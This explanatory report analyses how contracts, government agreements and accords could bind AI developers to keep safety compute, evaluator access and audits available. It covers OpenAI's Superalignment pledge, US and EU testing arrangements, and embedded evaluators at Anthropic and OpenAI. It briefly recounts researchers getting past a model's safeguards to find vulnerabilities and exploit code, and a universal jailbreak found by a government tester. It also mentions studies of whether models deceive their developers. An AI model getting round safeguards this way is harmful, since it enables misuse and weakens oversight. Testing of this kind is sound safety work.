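# Contracts that bind AI developers to keep safety capacity and outside access available over time

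## How a contract can keep capacity or access available

A retention clause requires one party to a contract to keep a specified capacity, service or right of access available until a set date. Governments attach such clauses to factory subsidies, and electricity markets use them when paying for power stations to stand ready. Developers of advanced AI systems make promises with a similar purpose, such as to maintain outside evaluators' access to new models, keep a share of computing power reserved for safety research, or retain an oversight body's staff. Whether such a promise lasts depends on its wording, who can check compliance, what the developer loses by breaking it, and what happens if the developer is bought or runs out of money.

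OpenAI made a promise of this sort in July 2023, though not in a contract. It announced a new team, Superalignment, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than they are. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power) to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

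The team lasted ten months. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would move its work into other research. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, who all said it never received close to 20%. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence once Altman returned; one said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.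 In April 2026 Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The wording of OpenAI's promise makes it hard to tell whether the company broke it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the 20% figure meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI would be on schedule if it allocated 1% or 2% in the first year, and it would have until July 2027 to deliver the rest. The 20% applied to the compute secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total each time it bought more chips. OpenAI also did not explicitly promise the compute to the team. It dedicated the compute to a research problem, described the team as its main bet on that problem, and said that it expected many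 other teams to contribute, so work done elsewhere in the company could also count.

OpenAI also named no outside party to whom it owed the compute, no one who could inspect the allocation, and no consequence for falling short, so nobody outside the company had an obvious claim to bring. The looser kind of pledge is still in use. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the nonprofit that controls OpenAI committed $25 billion to charitable causes in October 2025 without giving a time frame. Its later pledge of $1 billion over the following year can at least be checked when that year ends.

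### What a developer can promise to keep

A retention clause can cover something other than computing power. Five things it could cover come up repeatedly in discussions of AI safety, and each needs a different unit of measurement.

| What stays available | A form of the duty that an outsider could measure | How a breach could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator access | Named outside assessors can test each new model for a set number of days before release | The developer supplies an earlier or more restricted version |
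| Audit rights | An auditor may inspect listed records at set intervals | The records arrive late or with gaps |
| Reserved computing power | A number of chip-hours per quarter, on a stated generation of chip | Old chips, or hours that nobody else wants, make up the total |
| Safety staff | A minimum number of full-time posts with stated duties | The same people spend their days on product work |
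| Older model versions | A stored copy that the developer can still run, until a stated date | The copy survives but the software needed to run it does not |

Some outside evaluators have recently begun working inside AI developers, with access to internal systems and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in its pilot.

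These promises also differ in cost. Storing a copy of an old model costs much less than reserving a block of chips, because the developer could use the chips to train its next model or serve paying customers. The reservation costs the developer the value of that other use, which rises when chips are scarce. A developer can therefore sign in good faith when the cost looks modest and find three years later that the same duty costs several times as much.

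### The parts of a retention contract

A contract meant to hold for years needs five parts: a duty, a term, a means of verification, a remedy, and rules for events that could end it early.

The duty states what the developer must keep available, in what quantity and quality, and for whom. If OpenAI's pledge had been a contract, a workable duty would have specified a number of chip-hours per quarter. It would also have specified the type of chip, since according to Tech Brew the team got the oldest machines.

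The contract's term needs a start date, an end date and a schedule in between. Without the schedule, a developer can put off everything it has promised until the final year, and nobody can show before then that it is late.

Verification covers who may inspect what, how often, and what happens if the developer refuses. In OpenAI's case, only insiders knew the figures. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares they had already earned. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company take those shares back from anyone who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Even if it was never used, the provision gave the people most likely to know of a shortfall a financial reason not to report it.

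A developer may escape a long-term duty through termination, sale or insolvency. Termination matters most in practice, because if either side can end a ten-year duty on thirty days' notice, the duty is only secure for thirty days. On a sale, a buyer that takes the developer's assets but not the company itself may not take on the contract, so careful parties add a change-of-control clause, which sets out what happens to the contract if someone buys one of them. In insolvency, a US company can use rejection, its power under bankruptcy law to stop performing an unfinished contract and leave the other side with a claim for money. Drafters could also overlook internal reorganisation. If OpenAI's pledge had been a duty owed to "the Superalignment team", the duty would have lost its recipient when OpenAI disbanded the team. This is a reason to owe the duty to an outside party or to tie it to a function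 rather than a department.

### Remedies

A repayment clause, or clawback, obliges the developer to return some or all of the money it received if it breaks the retention clause. A flat clause requires full repayment whenever the breach occurs, while a declining clause requires repayment only in proportion to the unexpired term. If a developer received G for a term of T years and breached after t years, it would owe G × (T − t) / T under a declining clause. A developer that took $100 million for five years and stopped after four would owe $100 million under the flat clause and $20 million under the declining one. The declining clause is easier to defend as fair, since the other party received four years of compliance, but it leaves little money at stake towards the end of the term.

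Liquidated damages are a sum, fixed in the contract, that a party must pay if it breaches, often a set amount per week or per missing unit. *A theory of efficient penalty*, an article on such clauses, lists the usual reasons for including them. Parties hope to avoid litigation or at least settle before trial, they want grounds for keeping deposits, and some want an extra incentive to perform on time. For a retention clause, the main advantage is that the promisee, the party to whom the developer owes the duty, does not have to prove in court what a month without access was worth.

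A court order to perform would give the promisee the promised capacity or access itself, but English courts ordinarily refuse such an order where money would be an adequate substitute. According to the UK Supreme Court in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the standard exceptions are land and certain goods, such as ships, which the law treats as unique. An evaluator could argue that access to a particular unreleased model is also unique, because no one else sells it. A claim to generic computing power looks weaker, since the promisee could use the damages to rent chips elsewhere. Judges are also wary of orders that would require them to supervise a running business. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords declined to order a company to go on running a supermarket that its lease obliged it to keep open. The lease term was in effect a retention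 clause, and the landlord received only damages for its breach.

Security is money or a guarantee that the promisor provides in advance, so that the promisee can collect even if the promisor later cannot pay. It may be a bond, a bank's letter of credit, or escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the parties meet agreed conditions. Under the contract in *Cavendish*, the buyer of a stake in an advertising group paid $31.5 million into escrow at completion, for release in four instalments as the group's restructuring took effect.

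A step-in right lets the promisee, or someone it appoints, take over running a service when the contractor fails. It suits a service with its own premises and staff. Its natural use in AI is narrower. A third party with a copy of an older model could keep it running for researchers, but an outside evaluator could not take over a developer's safety department.

### Limits on penalties

Courts in the United States and England will not enforce a penalty for breaking a contract that is set so high that nobody would dare to break it. The two countries have different limits on how large the sum can be.

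American courts often follow the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, a summary of judge-made law by a private body of lawyers. Under section 356, the parties may fix damages only at an amount that is reasonable given the loss they anticipated or the breach caused, and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is a penalty, and courts will not enforce it. The same rule exists in statute for sales of goods. Under the Massachusetts General Court's version, *Section 2-718*, the inconvenience of getting an adequate remedy another way also counts.

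This is awkward for safety promises. If a nonprofit evaluator loses access to a developer's models, its own loss may be only some wasted staff time. It asked for the clause because a dangerous flaw might otherwise go unfound, but that loss would fall on the public and may never happen. Difficulty of proof counts in the clause's favour, but the promisee still has to show some connection between the sum and a loss. This is easier if it paid for the access. A funder that gave $100 million for ten years of access and got six has plainly lost close to $40 million, which is a reason to base the remedy on repayment.

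English law leaves more room. In *Cavendish*, Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption held that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, so the test is not only whether the sum was a genuine estimate of loss. They relied on a 1915 case in which the tyre maker Dunlop charged a dealer £5 for every tyre or tube sold below list price. No single sale below list price could have cost Dunlop £5, but the House of Lords upheld the charge, and one of the judges did so because Dunlop had an interest in protecting its whole distribution system from undercutting. A public body that buys evaluator access could similarly argue that its interest lies in continuous oversight rather than in the loss from one missed test. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause.

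The UK Supreme Court also accepted that a term may be meant to deter the other side from certain conduct. Such a term is no more objectionable than an inducement, as long as it is not extravagant, but nobody has a proper interest in simply punishing a defaulter. Where well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiated the contract, judges start from a strong presumption that the parties knew best. Cavendish, the buyer of a business, had negotiated with the sellers for six months, with experienced commercial lawyers on both sides. The contract allowed Cavendish to withhold the remaining instalments of the price if Talal El Makdessi, one of the sellers, competed with the business. He did, and the court upheld the clause.

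An English court will refuse to enforce a clause that sets an excessive sum for breach, rather than reduce the sum. The promisee must then prove its ordinary damages, which could be close to nothing for a lost right of access. Several other legal systems are less strict, and in 1978 the Council of Europe's ministers recommended that courts be able to reduce a manifestly excessive sum.

Setting the money aside in advance does not avoid the limit. The English penalty rule grew out of bonds, in which a debtor promised to pay a large sum unless he performed some other duty. The holder could sue for the full sum without proving any loss until the courts, and then statutes of 1696 and 1705, limited him to his actual loss. Section 356 of the American Law Institute's text treats bonds in the same way. Courts can strike down deposits too, as the Privy Council did with a forfeitable 25% deposit in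 a Jamaican land sale where 10% was customary.

Drafting offers a partial way around the English rule against penalties, which applies only to the consequences of a breach. If a contract obliges a developer to keep capacity available and to pay a sum if it fails, that sum can be a penalty. But if the contract imposes no such duty and only provides that the developer will pay a sum in any quarter in which the capacity is missing, the payment is one of the terms of the bargain and cannot be a penalty. Oil and gas buyers use similar "take or pay" contracts, under which they pay for an agreed quantity whether or not they take it. Judges do look at a clause's substance rather than its label, however, and in 2012 Australia's High Court extended its own rule to some payments that involve no breach, a step the UK Supreme Court declined to follow. Without a duty to keep capacity available, the promisee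 also cannot get a court order requiring the developer to do so, and the developer is free to pay and stop.

### When breach pays

At some point during the term, the developer compares what it would cost to keep performing with what it stands to lose by stopping. The remaining cost of performing, C, includes the value of whatever else the developer could do with the same chips or people. If it breaches, it owes a sum L, but it will have to pay only if someone discovers the breach and decides to pursue it, which happens with probability p. Even then, the promisee seldom collects all of L, because claims settle at a discount, courts reduce them, and bankrupt companies pay only a small fraction of what they owe. The share of L that the promisee does collect is r.

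If the developer performs, it spends C. If it stops, it saves C and expects to lose p × r × L. Breach therefore pays when

C > p × r × L

A developer that still has to spend $80 million to perform a contract may gain by breaking it, even if the contract sets L at $100 million. If the chance of discovery and pursuit is 0.7 and the promisee would recover half of what it is owed, the developer's expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $35 million. It would be $45 million better off if it stopped performing.

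Better monitoring alone would not make performing the cheaper course. Even if discovery and pursuit were certain, the expected loss would rise only to $50 million. Full security with p still at 0.7 would bring it to $70 million, which also falls short. With L at $100 million, the product of p and r has to reach 0.8, so both must be high. At 0.9 each, the expected loss is $81 million, and performing is slightly cheaper than breaching. The alternative is to raise L to about $229 million, nearly three times the remaining cost of performance, without changing p or r. Under the penalty rule, a court that found such a sum excessive would refuse to enforce it.

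This is why withholding money is more attractive than claiming it back. Cavendish had not yet paid the instalments it kept from Makdessi, so it had nothing to collect, and r was in effect 1. Under a declining repayment clause, if performance costs the same every year, the remaining cost and the sum owed fall in proportion, so the developer's incentive to break the contract is no stronger in year four than in year one. If the yearly cost rises, as it may for reserved chips in a shortage, the clause gives weaker protection in the last years.

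Real values of C are hard to find, but they need not be small. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own estimate for monitoring it introduced in 2026, which is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. A 20% overhead would add $80 million to work that would cost $400 million unmonitored.

For the 2023 pledge L was zero, so on this formula breach was worthwhile if keeping the pledge cost anything. Only reputation, future business and the response of regulators backed the promise, and the formula leaves them out. If a developer is known for dropping its commitments, governments and large customers may ask it for stricter terms, or legislators may turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The developer may also lose staff. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the months before his report, one of whom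 said he had lost trust in its leadership, although Kahn does not trace those departures to the compute. In the worked example, these losses together would have to exceed $45 million before the developer was better off keeping its promise.

The formula also assumes that a company weighs liabilities as a single careful accountant would. The managers who turned down the Superalignment team's requests were working within a quarterly budget. A liability that might fall due several years later, perhaps under their successors, would have influenced them less than p × r × L suggests, unless the contract made some of the money payable every quarter.

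## US government testing agreements with AI developers, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced AI models and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Unlike OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute, these promises were made to a named recipient. A memorandum of understanding is a statement of intended cooperation whose legal force depends on its wording. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

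NIST did not announce an end date, a minimum number of days for testing, a notice period for leaving, or any consequence if a company failed to supply a model. It also did not define "major model", so an outsider could not tell whether a company that withheld a smaller model from testing had broken its agreement.

The Trump administration inherited the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but it continued to test models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's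 AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST did not explain what the parties had changed, so it is unclear whether the testers now have more access or less.

According to the May 2026 announcement, CAISI evaluates models before release, assesses them afterwards, and carries out related research. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST also said the parties drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. This lets CAISI ask for a new kind of test without signing a new agreement, but it could also let a developer offer less. NIST has announced no duration, exit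 terms or remedy for any of the five companies, so based on what is public, a developer that stopped sending models would owe the government nothing.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told officials to design a process for reviewing the most capable models before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). The leading developers agreed to the resulting voluntary framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. Under it, a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before launch. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the administration did not plan to publish the text. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that are "state-of-the-art" and present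 a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. In September the text was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, the public could not check whether a developer that withheld a model was following the framework.

### The settlement over Anthropic's export controls

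Anthropic made more specific promises in June 2026, after the government had shut down two of its products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive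 to suspend access* (2026), and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular product. A letter to the department, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), called this a significant new use of export controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

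The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its own weaker models and some competitors' models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said this blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether.

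Accounts of what Anthropic promised in return differ. Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, and the German broadcaster DW reported its three undertakings. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own post lists more commitments. For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, the company will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the evaluators. It will also tell officials about significant ways to bypass its safeguards, set up teams for joint research, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

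The public record does not quite establish that both lists were conditions for getting the models back, though Spencer Fane treats them that way. Lutnick's "protocols" might include early access, but Reuters' list contains nothing about compute. Anthropic described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and said these commitments would grow as the government completed its framework. Lutnick may therefore never have made the compute a condition of lifting the controls.

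Anthropic's compute promise is also weaker in one respect than OpenAI's 2023 promise, which specified a percentage and a four-year period. Anthropic did not specify a number of chip-hours, a type of chip or an end date, so any allocation it considers significant would satisfy the wording. Its early-access promise has no end date either, and Anthropic did not say who decides whether a model materially advances the frontier.

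DW reported that Lutnick's letter allows the department to shut the models down again if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change. In the earlier formula for when breach pays, L is very large, because the June order stopped all of Anthropic's sales of two leading models for more than two weeks. The government would not have to collect any money, so r is close to 1. The rule against penalties does not protect Anthropic, because the department's power to shut the models down comes from regulation, not from a contract.

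Anthropic could face this sanction even if it keeps every promise, because circumstances may change, and that weakens its incentive to comply. The sanction gives Anthropic a reason to keep a promise only to the extent that breaking it makes new controls more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that new controls would cost the company $1 billion, and that it sees a 10% chance of them in the coming year if it complies and a 25% chance if it does not. Its expected loss would be $100 million if it complied and $250 million if it did not, so the sanction would give it a reason to spend up to $150 million on compliance. If officials seemed equally likely to act either way, the sanction would give it no reason to comply. Spencer Fane found that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and guarantees no process, which makes it hard for Anthropic to estimate how much complying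 lowers its risk.

It is also doubtful that export controls could enforce the compute promise. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick tied the withdrawal to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product will reach people who should not have it. A shortage of chips for joint research has no obvious connection to that danger, and a court might ask for one. In any case, only the Commerce Department can use export controls, so a researcher who lost the promised compute could complain to the department but would have no claim against Anthropic.

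### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page document as voluntary. The accord has four layers: each company should monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it independently, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

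When a foreign investment raises a security risk, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can negotiate conditions with the parties. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security Newswire and written by someone whose team at CFIUS negotiated them. The Accord is not a CFIUS agreement and does not have to meet this demanding standard, but the comparison shows how a government drafts agreements it intends to enforce.

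The same author objects to the words "believe" and "should" in the Accord's central sentence, in which the signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Government lawyers would strike out both words, because nobody could prove such a statement false. Anyone could check whether a company had kept a promise that it "shall" hire an auditor by a certain date, but a company that only believes it should hire one can leave the post empty for years without contradicting itself. The author finds the firmer word "will" only near the end, where the companies say that they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

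The wording has somewhat more substance than that criticism suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, including a later sentence in which the signatories say "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. That sentence reads as a promise, but the document describes the controls and audits it covers only in general terms.

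By the CFIUS standard, the Accord is weakest on enforcement. It has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". On monitoring, it names no federal agency to supervise the companies. According to the National Law Review, it also has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what methods to use, or whether anyone publishes the results. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the findings to itself. Effectiveness is harder to judge. An outside audit backed by a board committee could uncover real problems, but the Accord does not say what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious one.

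In December the parties added dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. This improves on the earlier "should", because an outsider can now check whether each company has an auditor. However, the dates only set when the arrangements begin, not how long a company must keep its auditor.

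### Whether the FTC could enforce a broken promise

A public promise can have legal consequences even without a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against deceptive business practices, which a company may break by advertising a safeguard it does not have. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. He is also a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to these companies.

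The FTC has used this power to obtain long-term duties before. In 2011 it accused Google of breaking its privacy promises when it launched a social network called Buzz. Google settled and accepted an order that required independent privacy assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over a charge that it had violated the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. The order was effectively a retention clause, since it had a fixed term, scheduled checks and a penalty for violations.

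The FTC would have a harder case under the Accord. It would need to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices, and the sentence with "believe" and "should" is mostly opinion. The FTC would therefore have to rely on the statement that the companies "are committed", or on what each company says later. OpenAI has since gone further than the Accord's wording. In a post quoted in IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it said that under the Accord "we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", which its new arrangement with embedded evaluators would support. If OpenAI dropped the assessments but still claimed to have them, the FTC could compare a clear statement with the facts.

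A company can avoid that problem by announcing that it is ending its audits, because deception law punishes conduct that contradicts a company's statements. Customers who bought under a long-term promise might still have a complaint. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually has to obtain an order and then show that the company breached it, as it did with Google. The FTC decides whether to bring a case, so an evaluator who lost access could not compel one. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who led the agency under President Biden, called the technology industry's self-regulation "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act.

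### Access backed by statute

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission no longer needs a developer's consent to evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that people can use for many different tasks. The Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are not sufficient, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access to the model, including the source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

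Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, whereas Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no process for disputing new controls. The duty to give access has no expiry date and applies to whoever provides the model, so a buyer that takes over a developer's models also takes on the duty.

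The Commission's power is narrower than CAISI's agreements in one respect. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it does not guarantee the Commission a test before launch. The Commission also decides when to evaluate, and if it seldom did so, developers would have little reason to expect an inspection.

Illinois will instead require annual safety audits from 2028. These are easier to plan for and harder to avoid than inspections that may never happen, but a later law could override the requirement before it starts. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft federal law that, according to Spencer Fane, would require independent verification of large AI developers and suspend state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. If Congress passed it at the end of 2026, the suspension could last until the end of 2029 and cover the first two years of Illinois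 audits.

### What voluntary access has delivered

The best argument for the voluntary agreements is that they produced tests while legislators were still drafting bills. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. In October, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring says would include independent third-party evaluation. The working relationship also helped during the dispute over Fable, when CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lifting the controls might have taken longer if the two sides had first had to negotiate access.

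NIST did not break down the figure of 40 by developer, or say how many tests took place before release and how many led a company to change a model. The companies took part voluntarily, so the figure does not show what would happen if testing threatened a valuable launch. Just Security's main objection to Trump's June order is that a voluntary regime cannot bind a developer "who would rather not be bound".

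Testers may also lack adequate access to the version of a model that is released. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across a range of requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, but OpenAI released the model anyway. A contract could address this by entitling the tester to a minimum number of days with the version the company intends to launch. Under the US framework of August, officials reportedly took a step in this direction by asking developers to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

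In September it became unclear whether the British institute would get access to new models at all. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers saw them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get the models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. A binding contract would not have protected the institute from a lawful US ban on sharing the models. If the US had only made a request, though, a contract would have given the companies an existing duty to cite and consequences for breaching it.

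The American centre has a different problem, which developers' promises cannot solve. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it had no permanent director as of November 2026. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so the public would not learn what its tests found even if every developer kept supplying models as agreed.

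## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The American government centre no longer publishes its research, but private evaluators working inside two of the developers it tests can publish much of what they find. In an essay on 12 September 2026 that urged the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting such evaluators. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. Both companies have since signed agreements, on quite different terms.

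Publication was a difficult point in the negotiations. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, the developer's employees would have watched the evaluators at work. Another would have barred anyone embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that the sources' account did not match all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of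 reports.

The fear of leaks has some basis. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Access to systems and staff

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. The most detailed public account is of its agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months.

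| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models work against their developer |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Models, code, data and records relevant to the four claims |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
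| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Only employees whom OpenAI selects |
| Length | No end date reported | Four months |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Right to stay or renew | None public | None public |

The two agreements differ most on access to staff. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo can suggest OpenAI employees to speak to, but OpenAI chooses them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo must also send follow-up questions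 about confidential information through the company. Apollo could therefore miss a problem known only to employees OpenAI did not select.

The main technical information Anthropic withholds from evaluators is the model's architecture, the design of its network. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. Evaluators have to ask for architectural details, and Anthropic decides whether to share them. The company says it generally tries to do so, after an internal review, when the question is important enough.

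Anthropic has three tiers for evaluators. An organisation in the lowest tier carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator in the middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

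The tiers let Anthropic extend trust gradually, and it has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the current review. It does not appear to have published criteria for moving an evaluator between tiers. So a contract that guaranteed METR "evaluator status" for five years would guarantee little, because Anthropic could honour it by keeping METR in the lowest tier.

OpenAI's other three agreements are with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. In November, METR and OpenAI agreed only preliminarily to a second assessment, which would cover the systems OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour. Transluce, a research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are adequate,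 and in 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

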